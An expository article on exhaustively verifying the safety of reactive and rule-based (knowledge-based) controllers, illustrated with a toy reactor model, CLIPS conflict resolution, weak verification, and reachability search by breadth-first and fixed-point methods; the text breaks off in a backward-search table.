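# Checking safety over all possible runs of a knowledge-based controller, and why exhaustive verification is often infeasible

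## What does it mean to check every run of a controller?

A controller is a device or program that repeatedly reads inputs from machinery, decides what to do, and acts. Examples include a household thermostat and the system that pushes control rods into a nuclear reactor when the core gets too hot. Some controllers compute their actions from a fixed formula. Others, called knowledge-based controllers, store explicit facts and rules and use a general inference procedure to derive each action from them. Exhaustive verification means proving mathematically that no sequence of inputs can bring the controller and the machinery it controls (the plant) into an unsafe state. It belongs to formal methods, the branch of computer science that treats programs and circuits as mathematical objects and proves statements about them.

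The usual alternative is testing, in which an engineer feeds the controller some inputs and compares what it does with what it should do. Baier and Katoen (2008), in *Principles of Model Checking*, put testing at 30% to 50% of the cost of a software project. They point out that it can reveal errors but never show that there are none, because nobody can try every path through a program of realistic size. Lamport (1977), in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, had already made this point about programs in which several processes run at once, where the number of possible execution sequences is enormous. Lamport instead proved statements about all the sequences at once.

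### Systems that keep going

Unlike the many programs that compute an answer and stop, a controller has no final answer. Manna and Pnueli (1990), in *A Hierarchy of Temporal Properties*, use the term reactive system for a program whose main role is to maintain an interaction with its environment. Their examples include programs that control industrial plants. Describing a reactive system requires describing its behaviour over time.

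Checking every run of a controller is harder than it sounds. In *Statecharts in the Making*, Harel (2009) recalls consulting in the early 1980s on the electronics of the Lavi, an Israeli fighter aircraft. When Harel asked the engineers what happened when the pilot pressed a certain button, they found the answer in one volume of the specification. When Harel asked whether that was still true with an infrared missile locked on a ground target, somebody found a clause in the other volume that gave a different answer. By the eighth or ninth such question, even the Air Force, which was the customer, did not know the answer.

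The effect of the button depended on the condition of the aircraft when the pilot pressed it, which is called its state. In *Introduction to Embedded Systems*, Lee and Seshia define a state as an encoding of everything about the past that affects how the system reacts to present or future inputs. They give the example of a counter that tracks the cars in a parking garage. The counter stands at ten whether a hundred cars have come in and ninety have left, or ten have come in and none has left, and which of these happened makes no difference to how it behaves from then on. The state of a controller and its plant has to include the contents of the controller's memory and any temperatures, pressures and valve positions that can affect what happens next.

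An input arrives, such as a sensor reading or the press of a switch, and the system moves from its current state to a next one. That move is a step. Merz, in *Model Checking*, writes the whole arrangement down as a transition system, which consists of

- a set S of states,
- a non-empty subset I of initial states,
- a set A of actions,
- a relation δ, a set of triples (s, a, s′), each of which means that action a can take the system from state s to state s′.

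A run is an infinite sequence of states s₀, s₁, s₂, … that begins in I and in which some action in δ links each state to the next. Runs are infinite because reactive systems have no natural end; if a system does halt, its last state is by convention repeated forever. The relation may also allow several next states for the same action, which lets a designer represent an unsettled choice or an unpredictable disturbance. A reachable state is one that occurs in at least one run.

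Merz stresses that the analysis always applies to an abstract model of the system, which leaves things out. For example, the Needham–Schroeder protocol, in which two parties exchange a few messages to establish a shared secret over an insecure network, contained a serious flaw that went unnoticed for about 17 years, until researchers found it with automatic checking. To make the analysis feasible, Merz allows only three participants, gives each honest one a single session, and lets the intruder remember only one message. On this small model, a tool named SPIN takes a fraction of a second to find a counterexample, which is a run that contains the attack. After Merz repairs the protocol, SPIN confirms that the model meets all the stated requirements. Merz notes that this does not prove the protocol correct, because the model cannot reveal an error that arises only when an honest participant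 takes part in more than one session.

### A toy reactor

A reactor small enough to work through by hand will serve as a running example. Its state is a pair (t, i). The temperature t runs from 0 to 3, where 3 is a breach of the safety limit. The inhibit flag i is 0 or 1, and while it is 1 it keeps the control rods out. The start is (0,0). At each step two inputs arrive, heat h and an operator's switch s, each of them 0 or 1. The next state follows from the current one by two rules:

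- If t = 2 and i = 0, the rods go in and t becomes 1. Otherwise t becomes min(3, t + h), so that it rises by one if there is heat, stays put if there is none, and never goes above 3.
- If s = 1, the flag becomes 1. If s = 0, the flag becomes 0 when t was 0 at the start of the step, and otherwise stays as it was.

Neither rule looks foolish. An operator may have a good reason to hold the rods out for a moment, during a test of the instruments for instance, and a flag that clears itself in a cold reactor is one thing fewer to remember. If nobody touches the switch, the protection works. The temperature climbs to 2, the rods bring it back to 1, and however long the heat stays on it never gets to 3. But consider this run:

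| Step | h | s | State afterwards | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | – | – | (0,0) | The reactor is cold and the flag is clear |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | (1,1) | Heat arrives just as the operator presses the switch |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | (2,1) | The operator has let go, but t was 1, so the flag stays up |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | (3,1) | The rods ought to go in, and the flag keeps them out |

The operator pressed the switch once, for a single step. The fault comes from how the two rules combine. The flag clears only when the reactor is cold, but once this reactor is warm it never gets cold again, because the rods cool it only to 1.

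Checking the toy controller, or any real one, therefore means asking whether any run reaches an unsafe state. In the toy, that state is t = 3, and at least one run reaches it. A run counts however unlikely it is, even if it depends on a very oddly timed press of a switch. The answer does depend on which inputs the model allows. For example, the reactor is safe under the assumption that the operator never touches the switch.

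Testing would have found this fault. Six of the 64 possible three-step input sequences end in a breach, so a tester who tried a few dozen at random would very probably hit one. If the designers removed the inhibit flag, every test would pass, but the tester could not tell from the passes alone whether the reactor was safe or whether some longer, more unusual sequence would still cause a breach.

The toy also has an unreachable state, (3,0), which no run enters. The temperature can get to 3 only from 2 with the flag up, and the flag cannot come down again while the reactor is warm.

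The value 3 stands in for a real legal category. The eCFR, the online edition of the US federal regulations, defines a reactor's safety limits as limits on important process variables that are necessary to protect certain physical barriers. Lochbaum (2013) explains in *Nuclear Energy Activist Toolkit #5* that these barriers guard against an uncontrolled release of radioactivity. When a reactor exceeds a safety limit, its operators must shut it down and may not restart it without formal authorization from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

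### Safety and liveness

"The temperature never reaches 3" is a safety property, a requirement that something bad never happens. Lamport's 1977 paper introduced the term for programs, along with its counterpart liveness, a requirement that something must happen. Exact definitions came later, in *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985), which treats a property as a set of infinite sequences of states. A system has the property if all its runs are in the set. A property P is a safety property if every violation can no longer be undone after some finite number of states: for every sequence σ outside P, there is a number n such that every infinite sequence starting with the first n states of σ is also outside P.

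In *Model Checking of Safety Properties*, Kupferman and Vardi (2010) call such a beginning a bad prefix if no continuation can make the run satisfy the property. The four states in the table above are a bad prefix for "t never reaches 3". Even if the toy had a cooling system that lowered the temperature again on the fourth step, the run would still have reached 3. Kupferman and Vardi use the fact that a tool checking a safety property can confine its search to finite bad prefixes. The tool then returns a finite error trace that the engineer can read from beginning to end.

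*An introduction to model checking* (2008) works through a model of a lift that illustrates the difference between safety and liveness. The lift must never move outside the range of legal floors. This is a safety property, because any violation happens at a particular moment. The lift must also eventually serve every request. Someone who has waited for an hour has not yet seen a violation of this requirement, because the lift may still come. The requirement is a liveness property under Alpern and Schneider's definition, because every finite sequence of states has some continuation that satisfies it.

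Adding a deadline can turn a requirement that something eventually happens into a safety property. "The lift arrives within two minutes" is a safety property because if the lift hasn't arrived after two minutes, nothing that happens later can undo the failure. This is convenient for control engineering, where it is of little use to know only that the rods will go in eventually, and a requirement that they go in within two steps is a safety property.

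Alpern and Schneider also proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property, so any requirement on individual runs can be expressed as a combination of the two. Safety alone is easy to achieve. Manna and Pnueli describe a specification that forbids two processes from using a shared resource at the same time but doesn't require that either ever get it. A program in which no process ever gets the resource meets this specification. Similarly, a reactor that never starts up never breaches its limit, so a proof that no run reaches t = 3 doesn't show that the plant will produce any power.

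Some safety properties, such as "the temperature never rises on three steps in a row", concern more than a single moment, so no single pair (t, i) violates them. But if we add a third number to the state that counts consecutive rises, this property holds exactly when no reachable state has a count of 3. Lamport (2024), in *A Retrospective of Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, notes that with suitable extra variables, any safety property becomes a condition that must be true in every state of every run. Checking whether a run can reach a bad state can therefore cover any safety property, although each extra variable makes the state larger.

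### Counting runs and counting states

At every step the toy reactor can receive any of four combinations of h and s. Over 20 steps that gives 4²⁰ input sequences, or about 1.1 trillion. A computer that tried a million of them per second would take almost 13 days to try them all. For 40 steps it would take about 38 billion years.

Over the same 20 steps there are far fewer runs than input sequences, because a run is a sequence of states and different inputs can produce the same sequence of states. In state (2,0), for example, the rods go in whether h is 0 or 1. The toy has 20,411,251 distinct runs of 20 steps, which is still a large number for a machine with two rules. Since the reactor can go on forever, the number of complete runs is infinite.

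The toy, meanwhile, has eight states, because there are four temperatures and two positions of the flag. Lamport remarks in the retrospective that what a program does at any point depends only on its current state, not on how it got there. Two runs of the toy that both arrive in (1,1) have the same possible futures, even if one took a single step to get there and the other took a thousand, so those futures need to be examined only once. This is why Baier and Katoen's book can describe model checking, the automatic form of exhaustive verification, as a systematic inspection of all the states of a model, with no mention of listing runs. A huge number of runs is not an obstacle in itself, provided that a search algorithm can keep track of the states it has already seen.

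A large number of states is a different and more serious difficulty. The number of possible states is the product of the number of values each variable can take, so each additional on/off flag doubles it. A controller with 40 such flags has 2⁴⁰ possible states, the same 1.1 trillion as before, and inspecting them one at a time takes as much work as enumerating the input sequences did. Harel ran into this problem on the Lavi, where a single diagram of the whole aircraft would have been fruitless, partly because the number of states grows exponentially.

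The number of states can also be infinite. Lee and Seshia's garage with M spaces has M + 1 states, one for each possible count. By contrast, the state of their integrator, a component that adds up a continuously varying signal, can be any real number. A reactor model also has infinitely many states if it uses an exact temperature instead of the toy's four levels, as does any program with a counter that has no upper bound. No computer, however fast, can finish listing these states. Lamport writes that most algorithms have infinitely many states, because a finite limit on the numbers would only complicate the description. A proof is still possible. The method in Lamport's 1977 paper explicitly does not require a program's variables to take finitely many values, since the proof relies on what each step preserves and doesn't involve checking the states one by one.

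## What is a knowledge-based controller, and what are its runs?

An engineer can change the rules of a knowledge-based controller without changing its program. The toy reactor doesn't allow this, because its two rules are part of the definition of a step. Knowledge-based systems got their name because their performance depends critically on the facts and rules of thumb that experts use (Stefik 1982). The facts and if–then rules are stored in a knowledge base, and a program called the inference engine applies the rules to the facts (LIMSWiki, *Expert system*). The same engine can be used in a hospital or a power station by loading different rules.

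Nuclear engineers took up the idea early. Nelson (1982) describes REACTOR, an expert system under development at EG&G Idaho to help operators diagnose and treat reactor accidents. REACTOR was to combine two strategies. The event-oriented strategy was to identify which accident had happened, such as a break in a coolant pipe. The function-oriented strategy was to check whether the plant was still performing its necessary functions, such as cooling the core, and if not, find a way to restore them. Nelson represented part of the expert knowledge as response trees, which help an operator find a working arrangement of pipes and valves after some components have failed.

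REACTOR only gives advice, so its runs include what the operator does after receiving it. If the model lets the operator ignore the advice, a proof about the rules alone can't show that the plant stays safe. Good advice also doesn't necessarily improve an operator's performance. *Response tree evaluation* describes a 1983 experiment in which 28 reactor operators had to inject coolant and stop a temperature rise in a simulated reactor. The response tree aid did not improve their performance.

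The engineer Glen Castore worked at Honeywell on systems that act without a person reviewing their decisions. In *A Formal Approach to Validation and Verification for Knowledge-Based Control Systems*, Castore points out that a doctor has time to review a program's diagnosis and can disregard it. Such an informal check is unacceptable when the program itself flies an aircraft or runs a space station's life support.

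### The recognize-act cycle

To prove anything about such a program, we need to know exactly what one step does. Rushby and Crow (1990), in *Evaluation of an Expert System for Fault Detection, Isolation, and Recovery*, define this for a simplified version of CLIPS, a rule-based language from NASA. The program's working memory W is the set of facts it currently holds. In each recognize-act cycle, the program finds a rule whose conditions match the working memory and carries out that rule's actions. It repeats this cycle until no rule matches or a rule halts the program.

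A rule k consists of four sets of facts. The facts in Pₖ must be present and those in Nₖ absent. When the rule fires, it removes the facts in Rₖ and adds those in Aₖ. A condition may contain a variable, as in (valve x open), and a substitution θ states what the variable stands for. Then:

- Rule k is applicable if Pₖθ ⊆ W and W ∩ Nₖθ = ∅.
- Firing it turns W into (W − Rₖθ) ∪ Aₖθ.
- A function select(W) returns one applicable rule with its substitution, or a halt if there is none.

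The select function represents conflict resolution, the procedure that picks one rule when several could fire. In a version of the toy reactor written in this form, the sensors add the fact (heat) when heat arrives and the fact (switch) when the operator presses the switch.

| Rule | Present | Absent | Removes | Adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| warm-0 | (temperature 0), (heat) | – | (temperature 0), (heat) | (temperature 1) |
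| warm-1 | (temperature 1), (heat) | – | (temperature 1), (heat) | (temperature 2) |
| warm-2 | (temperature 2), (heat), (inhibit) | – | (temperature 2), (heat) | (temperature 3) |
| rods | (temperature 2) | (inhibit) | (temperature 2) | (temperature 1) |
| press | (switch) | – | (switch) | (inhibit) |
| clear | (temperature 0), (inhibit) | – | (inhibit) | – |

The behaviour differs slightly from before because rules now fire one at a time. For example, the rods can go in as soon as the temperature reaches 2, without waiting for the next input.

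### When the firing order decides the outcome

Suppose heat arrives in the cold reactor just as the operator presses the switch, as in the run that ended in a breach. Working memory now contains (temperature 0), (heat) and (switch). Both warm-0 and press are applicable, so conflict resolution has to choose between them.

Rushby and Crow list three criteria that CLIPS uses. Salience is a priority number that the programmer can give a rule. Recency favours rules that have only just become applicable. Refractoriness stops a rule that has just fired from firing again until the facts that enabled it have changed, since otherwise the program could fire the same rule forever. If all six reactor rules have equal salience, recency decides, and what happens depends on which of the two simultaneous inputs the program records first:

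| Order of recording | Rules that fire | Working memory afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| (heat), then (switch) | press, clear, warm-0 | (temperature 1) |
| (switch), then (heat) | warm-0, press | (temperature 1), (inhibit) |

In the first case, press adds (inhibit) while the reactor is still cold. This enables clear, which removes the flag before the reactor warms up, and the rods work normally from then on. In the second case, the reactor is already warm when the flag is set, so clear is not applicable. Two more bursts of heat raise the temperature to 3.

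The two cases begin with the same facts, so the state must include the order in which the facts arrived as well as the contents of working memory. Refractoriness also adds to the state. For example, if a rule sounds an alarm at temperature 2 and changes no facts, working memory is the same just before and just after the alarm. The rule is about to fire before the alarm, but afterwards refractoriness prevents it from firing again on the same facts.

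Rushby and Crow therefore replace select(W) with select(W, h), where h is the history, a list of the rules that have fired and the substitutions they used. A run of a rule-based controller is then a sequence of pairs (W, h), together with the condition of the plant. The history gets longer with every firing, so no pair ever occurs twice, and a search that relies on recognising states it has already seen will never find one. A practical check has to keep a summary of the history instead. For CLIPS, the agenda, which is the ordered list of rules waiting to fire, would be enough. Even the agenda can increase the number of states considerably, because ten waiting rules can be in 3,628,800 different orders.

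### Runs as paths through a graph

Castore proposed a way of reasoning about all the runs of such a controller at once. Castore's controllers switch between modes, each with its own conventional control law, and a rule-based supervisor determines which switches are possible. Each run corresponds to a graph of the knowledge and inferences that the controller used. A control graph connects these graphs and is made up of the decision points and the sources of knowledge. Every path through the control graph that begins at a point called START is a possible course of events. There are infinitely many such paths, because a path can go round even a single loop any number of times.

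Castore's specifications are statements in a branching-time logic, which can express claims about the different futures possible from a given point. Its operators include A for "on all paths", E for "on some path" and X for "at the next step". In the original toy reactor, AX(t = 1) is true in state (2,0), because the rods go in whatever the inputs are. EX(t = 3) is true in (2,1), where a burst of heat causes a breach, but AX(t = 3) is false there, because without heat the temperature stays at 2. Castore gives two example requirements for a real controller. The supervisor should always produce a finite set of modes and transitions, and that set should contain no infinite loops, so that the controller reaches a decision in every situation.

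Castore does not report applying the method to a controller. Rushby's *Quality Measures and Assurance for AI Software* (1988) calls Castore's work an exception in a field where almost nobody had tried mathematical verification, but adds that Castore gives no details.

### Does testing suit these systems?

Castore wanted proofs because testing and simulation seemed inappropriate for most knowledge-based systems. One reason was nondeterminism, meaning that the same input in the same state can give different outputs, so a test that passes once could fail when repeated. The reactor rules are deterministic if the state includes the order of the facts, and a tester who controls that order can repeat a test. They seem nondeterministic only when working memory alone is treated as the state. Rushby and Crow found that CLIPS appears to choose its rules deterministically.

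Part of Castore's argument still holds. The CLIPS documentation doesn't specify how the engine makes some choices, so another version of the engine may choose differently. In that case, tests on one version are weak evidence about the other. Rushby suggests that during testing the engine should explore all the successful paths instead of stopping at the first.

Castore's other reason was that experts are sometimes wrong, so nobody can expect an expert system always to be right, and there may be no correct output to compare a test result with. In *Validation and Testing of Knowledge-Based Systems* (1988), Rushby answers this by separating two kinds of requirement. Desired competency is how well a system should perform, which may be impossible to state precisely. Minimum competency is how badly it may perform, which can often be stated precisely. Rushby writes that for many systems the important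 question is "how badly can it fail?" Both kinds of requirement apply to AALPS, a program that plans how to load army equipment onto transport aircraft. The best plan is hard even to define, but the aircraft must stay balanced at every moment while the crew drops the equipment by parachute, and another program can check this by calculating the centre of gravity.

A minimum competency requirement can be tested as well as proved, so Castore's second reason doesn't count against testing in particular. But developers of the time tested very little. Rushby mentions formal evaluations that used ten cases for MYCIN, a medical program, and fifty for R1, which configured VAX computers. A year later, R1 was nominally in use, but a human expert was changing 40% to 50% of its configurations.

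### Weak verification

Modelling conflict resolution exactly is hard. Rushby and Crow thought a full description of select would amount to modelling the core of the CLIPS engine, so they left select unspecified and tried to prove properties that hold whatever it returns. They called this weak verification.

For a condition I on working memory, starting from W₀, the proof rule has two parts:

- I(W₀) is true.
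- For every rule k, substitution θ and working memory W, if I(W) is true and k is applicable, then I is still true after k fires.

A condition is an inductive invariant if it holds in every initial state and every applicable rule preserves it, including rules that the real engine would never choose at that point. It then holds in every reachable state. Rushby and Crow also give a version of this test for properties of a single step, such as "the temperature never falls by more than one". Their formal model has no inputs, so a proof for a controller must also cover the facts that sensors add between rule firings.

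Suppose the operator never touches the switch in the rule-based reactor. Working memory starts without (switch), (inhibit) or (temperature 3), and none of them can be added later. Only warm-2 adds (temperature 3), and it needs (inhibit). Only press adds (inhibit), and it needs (switch), which neither the rules nor the sensors ever add. The reactor is therefore safe for any conflict resolution, and we can prove this without knowing the agenda.

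Suppose instead that the operator presses the switch only when the reactor is cold, and that the programmer gives press the highest salience and clear the next highest. The flag then always comes down before the reactor can warm up, and no run reaches 3. Weak verification cannot prove this, because it must allow for an engine that fires warm-0 first. A failed proof may therefore mean that the program is unsafe, or only that its safety depends on the firing order.

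Rushby had already used the same reasoning in 1988 on part of a textbook example, an expert system that packs groceries. Three rules put large, medium and small items into bags. A bag is full when it holds 6 large, 12 medium or 24 small items, and it may break at 30 pounds. The heaviest large item weighs 4 pounds, and the heaviest medium and small items weigh 2 pounds each. The rule for large items adds one only to a bag that holds at most five others, so the bag weighs at most 24 pounds. The rule for medium items also keeps the weight to at most 24 pounds. But the rule for small items allows another one in any bag that isn't full. A bag with 14 small items of 2 pounds each weighs 28 pounds and isn't full, so the rule allows another item, which can break the bag. Here the failed proof reveals a real fault in the rules, which check how full a bag is but not how much it weighs.

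The proof involved looking at three rules once each. Rushby contrasts this with testing every order of up to 100 items from a shop with six products, which would take about 7.8 × 10⁷⁷ tests. That number counts the same items in a different sequence as a different order. Ignoring the sequence would leave about 1.7 billion tests, but this might not be right with a recency criterion.

### The astronaut's backpack

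The Manned Maneuvering Unit was a backpack with 24 nitrogen thrusters that let an astronaut fly around outside a spacecraft. It had two control systems, A and B, which normally shared the work in primary mode. If one failed, the pilot had to work out which system could still operate alone in backup mode. A prototype written in CLIPS automated this job for a much simplified model of the unit. If a system fired the wrong thrusters for a command, the program was supposed to test both systems in backup mode, switch to one that worked, and call for help if neither did.

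The program had 104 rules, 73 of which essentially encoded a table of the correct thrusters for each command. Rushby and Crow tried and failed to prove that it ran its tests in the right order. Once a side was suspected of a fault, working memory enabled both the rules that would test it in backup mode and the rule that would declare it good. No fact recorded that a test had taken place. The program declared a side good because no fault-detecting rule had fired, so those rules needed a chance to fire first.

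Nothing in the rules guaranteed this. The test rules fired first because they came earlier in the file, and that version of CLIPS fired earlier rules first when nothing else determined the order. The documentation explicitly says that this order is not guaranteed. When Rushby and Crow put the recovery rules before the test rules, the program flagged a side that was faulty in both modes as suspect, then declared it good without testing it. Weak verification cannot prove a property like this, which is true for one firing order and false for another. An engineer who ran only the original file on that version of CLIPS would not have seen the error.

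Other faults occurred without any change to the file. When there was no command, any thruster that fired was clearly faulty, but the program went into an infinite loop and never reported it. When there were several commands at once, no test rule matched, so the program tested nothing and reported that the system was working correctly. The real control electronics accept several commands at once, so a pilot could be told that a faulty unit was working correctly.

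Rushby and Crow found these two faults by testing, which is further evidence against Castore's view. They divided the possible inputs into 11 classes and ran thousands of cases. The program misbehaved in four of the classes, including two in which it announced a coupled failure before checking the second side but still recovered properly. The attempted proof complemented the tests, because it led to the discovery about the order of the file.

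Rushby and Crow also rewrote the program in BASIC, a simple conventional language, except for seven rules for tanks and thrusters. About 100 lines of BASIC replaced 97 rules that had taken up 1,467 lines. The BASIC version has each test next to its possible results, and a reader can follow what happens after each result.

This was one unusual program, a demonstration prototype that nobody had thoroughly tested. It followed a fixed procedure where an expert system would normally search. Rushby and Crow call it singularly unsuited to CLIPS, but they think the weaknesses it exposed are general. They recommended adding a testing mode to CLIPS that puts otherwise equal rules in a random order, which could have revealed the dependence on the file without any proof.

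### Proofs by machine

Checking a hundred rules by hand is tedious, but programs can do some of it. Many look for suspicious patterns in the rules without running them. *Principles and practice in verifying rule-based systems* (Preece, Shinghal and Batarekh, 1992) describes four types of anomaly: redundancy, ambivalence, circularity and deficiency. Simple static checks also helped with the backpack, where one rule added the fact (checking thruster) instead of (checking thrusters). An anomaly probably indicates an error, but a set of rules without anomalies can still have a run that ends in a breach.

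A more ambitious approach is to give the rules to a theorem prover, a program that looks for proofs of logical statements. Waldinger and Stickel (1991), in *Proving properties of rule-based systems*, turn questions about a set of rules into conjectures for a prover called SNARK, which can reason by mathematical induction and handle rules that delete facts. The journal version, *Proving Properties Of Rule-Based Systems* (1992), explains that the axioms describe the rules, how the rule language works and the subject the rules are about. To check safety, one can conjecture that the program can never reach a certain condition. By 1991, Waldinger and Stickel had applied SNARK only to simple sets of rules. They also found that trying to prove a series of conjectures helped them work out a specification gradually, and that an engineer could use the result to rebuild the system as conventional software.

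Sinz, Küchlin and Lumpp, researchers at the University of Tübingen and IBM, went further and checked parts of a commercial product in *Verification of the IBM System Automation's Expert System* (2001). The software operates computer centres by starting, stopping and supervising applications and moving them to another computer after a failure. It is therefore a knowledge-based controller whose plant consists of computers. According to IBM's patent *Loop detection in rule-based expert systems*, each rule changes the value of a single variable. The rules may have priorities, and their conditions may also depend on external variables that the expert system doesn't control.

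Suppose one rule changes an application's status from "stopped" to "starting", and another changes it back whenever a service that the application needs is down. Each rule is sensible on its own, but if the service stays down, the two will fire in turn forever and the controller will never reach a decision. Castore's requirement of no infinite loops would rule this out. Sinz, Lumpp and colleagues (2002), in *Detection of dynamic execution errors in IBM system automation's rule-based expert system*, used a logic of programs to ask whether execution of IBM's rules always terminates and whether it is deterministic. They translated these questions into propositional logic, whose variables are either true or false, and used automatic solvers to answer them. They found bugs that prevented termination.

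The translation was possible because each variable in the rules has finitely many values. The questions were also narrower than a full safety check, since rules that always produce a decision may still produce a bad one.

### Are rules easy to verify because they are declarative?

Rushby and Crow call it a dangerous delusion to think that rule-based languages are declarative, meaning that one can understand the rules without thinking about how the engine executes them. Supporters of these languages often make this claim. If they were right, an engineer could verify each rule as a statement about the plant and add or change rules without worrying about the sequence of events. The backpack program is strong evidence that a programmer can come to depend on the engine without realising it, but one example cannot establish how rules behave in general.

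The definitions of the recognize-act cycle are better evidence. If rules only add facts and test only for facts that are present, a rule that can fire now can still fire later. Without halts, all firing orders therefore end with the same facts if they continue until there is nothing new to add. The claim is close to the truth for rules like these, such as a simple set that classifies symptoms. Controllers rarely meet these conditions, because a new temperature has to replace the old one, and a rule such as rods tests that something is absent.

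An automatic test of whether the order matters exists for a related kind of system, in which rules rewrite formulas. For every pair of rules that could rewrite the same part of a formula, it checks that both choices can lead to the same result. Rushby and Crow show that this isn't enough for rules like those of CLIPS. In their example, one rule replaces A with B and another replaces A with C. B then becomes D, and C becomes D only if E is absent. Starting from A alone, both choices end in D. Starting from A and E, one choice ends in D and E, while the other gets stuck at C and E. The test misses this because the difference depends on E, which neither of the competing rules mentions.

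Rules can also be misleading because they look like logical formulas. Rushby repeats an example from Ginsberg of two formulas that are logically consistent because both are true whenever p is false. Read as rules, they would add both q and its negation to working memory whenever p and r are true.

Weak verification gives "declarative" a more useful meaning, because it can prove only properties that hold however the engine selects rules. A program can have some properties of this kind and others that depend on the firing order, as the rule-based reactor does. For a safety requirement, it is worth writing the rules so that the proof holds for any order, even if that means adding conditions that the present engine makes unnecessary.

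Rushby suggested that when a program generates a system's rules from a model, engineers might do better to treat the rules as compiled code and examine the model instead. Two systems for diagnosing faults in a satellite's power supply provided some support, though each was tested on only 14 simulated failures, too few to prove much. Engineers wrote the first system's 110 rules by hand. A checking tool found seven problems in them, and the system correctly diagnosed 10 of the failures. A program generated the second system's 75 rules from a model of the power supply. The tool found no problems in them, the system correctly diagnosed all 14 failures, and development took half as long.

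## How can infinitely many runs be checked without listing them?

A state is reachable exactly when some run contains it. To check whether any of the toy reactor's infinitely many runs breaches the safety limit, we therefore only need to check whether the reactor can get from (0,0) to (3,0) or (3,1). We can answer this reachability question by looking for a path through a graph whose points are the eight states and whose arrows are the possible steps.

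This works only if the state includes all the history that matters, because a search follows each arrow regardless of how the system got there. Suppose an engineer models only the temperature and leaves out the flag. At temperature 2, the real reactor cools to 1 if the flag is clear, and otherwise stays at 2 or rises to 3, so the reduced model has to allow all three. If the switch is disconnected, the flag is never set and the real reactor is safe, but a search of the reduced model still reports the unsafe run 0, 1, 2, 3. If the engineer forgot the flag existed and allowed only the step from 2 to 1, the search would miss the breach that can happen when the switch works. Rule-based controllers carry the same risk, because working memory doesn't include the order of the waiting rules.

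### Requirements that concern several steps

Suppose that whenever the temperature reaches 2, it must be below 2 again within two steps. No single pair (t, i) violates this requirement, but we can add a monitor automaton to the model. This is a small machine that reads each state of the run, without influencing the reactor, and enters an error location once a violation occurs. Here it needs four locations, 0, 1, 2 and error. It counts consecutive states with t ≥ 2 and returns to 0 when the temperature drops below 2. If the count reaches three, it enters the error location and stays there.

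Each state of the combined model, called the product, pairs a reactor state with a monitor location. There are 8 × 4 = 32 pairs, of which 10 are reachable, and reaching the error location takes at least four steps. One run that leads there is (0,0), (1,1), (2,1), (2,1), (2,1). The operator presses the switch once, the heat stops when the reactor reaches 2, and the temperature stays there because the flag keeps the rods out. This run misses the deadline without breaching the safety limit.

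RWTH Aachen's *Verifying Regular Safety Properties* explains why the method is correct. A system violates a safety property exactly when one of its runs begins with a bad prefix, and the monitor enters its error location exactly when it has read a bad prefix. So it is enough to check that no reachable pair contains the error location.

A monitor can be hard to build. Kupferman and Vardi show that if the requirement is a formula of linear temporal logic, a common language for properties of runs, the size of an automaton that recognises every bad prefix can be doubly exponential in the length of the formula. However, the monitor needs to catch only one bad prefix of each violating run. One that always raises the alarm a step late still catches every violation. Kupferman and Vardi found that for natural safety formulas, building such a monitor is no harder than building the automaton that model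 checkers already use for general properties.

Some safety properties have no finite monitor. The Chennai Mathematical Institute gives the example of a requirement that one event never occurs more often than another. A monitor would have to store the difference between the two counts, which can grow without limit.

### Searching layer by layer

Pelánek, in *Fighting State Space Explosion*, gives the basic search in a few lines. It uses a set called Visited, which holds the states found so far, and a list called Wait, which holds those whose next steps it still has to examine. A version that also returns a counterexample works as follows:

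1. Put the initial states into both Visited and Wait.
2. If Wait is empty, report that the system is safe. Otherwise remove the state that has waited longest.
3. If this state is unsafe, follow the recorded links back to an initial state and report the resulting run.
4. Otherwise work out every possible next state. Add each one that is not yet in Visited to both Visited and Wait, with a link to the state it came from. Return to instruction 2.

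The search must stop if the model is finite, because each state enters Wait at most once and every round removes one. Its answer is also correct. If it reports a run, each state in that run is linked to the next by a real step. If it reports that the system is safe, Visited contains every state of every run, and the search found none of them unsafe. This follows by induction on any run s₀, s₁, s₂, … The initial state s₀ is in Visited, and whenever sₖ is in Visited, the search has examined all its next steps, so sₖ₊₁ is in Visited too.

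Taking the oldest state first makes this a breadth-first search, which deals with all the states one step from the start before any that are two steps away. The counterexample it returns is therefore as short as possible. On the toy reactor, if the search continues after finding the breach, it goes like this:

| Depth | New states | Total found |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0,0) | 1 |
| 1 | (1,0), (0,1), (1,1) | 4 |
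| 2 | (2,0), (2,1) | 6 |
| 3 | (3,1) | 7 |
| 4 | none | 7 |

The search finds the breach at depth 3. If it examined (1,0) before (1,1), it reports the run (0,0), (1,0), (2,1), (3,1). Unlike in the earlier counterexample, the operator presses the switch when the reactor is already warm. A designer who responded to the first counterexample by blocking the switch in a cold reactor would not have fixed the fault.

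Seven states with four combinations of inputs each make 28 single steps to examine. These cover all the runs of the toy, however long.

The search can stop at the first unsafe state, which helps in practice. Merz observes that faulty systems often have many more reachable states than correct ones, because an error breaks the restrictions that kept the system within bounds. But the toy with a disconnected switch has only three reachable states, (0,0), (1,0) and (2,0), instead of the seven it has when the switch works.

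### The same search as an equation

For a set X of states, let post(X) be the set of states the system can reach in one step from a state in X. Let I be the set of initial states, and define F(X) = I ∪ post(X). The set R of reachable states satisfies R = F(R), because a state is reachable exactly when it is initial or one step after a reachable state. A set that F leaves unchanged is a fixed point of F.

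The toy has two fixed points, the seven reachable states and the full set of eight. The full set is a fixed point because (3,0) can step to itself, so F keeps (3,0) once it is in the set, even though no run reaches it. R is the least fixed point. Every other fixed point contains R because any fixed point must include the initial states, then every state one step from them, and so on through all the layers.

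Applying F repeatedly to the empty set produces R. In the toy example, the sets have 0, 1, 4, 6 and 7 members, and the next application changes nothing. A lecture from EPFL, the technical university in Lausanne, proves that, in general, R is the union of I, post(I), post(post(I)) and so on. Each application adds at least one state until the set reaches R, so a system with n states needs at most n applications. The equation refers only to whole sets, so a tool that can compute post(X) from a formula for X doesn't have to visit the states one by one.

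### Searching backwards

The search can also run backward from the set U of unsafe states. Let pre(X) be the set of states from which at least one step leads into X. The search keeps adding pre of the states found so far until no new states appear. The resulting set Z is the least solution of Z = U ∪ pre(Z), and the system is unsafe exactly when Z contains an initial state. In the branching-time logic that Castore used, where F means "at some time", Z is the set of states where EF(t = 3) is true.

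| Round | Added with the switch working | Added with the switch disconnected |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (3,0), (3,1) | (3,0), (3,1) |
| 1 | (2,1) | (2,1) |
| 2 | (1,0), (1,1) | (1,1) |
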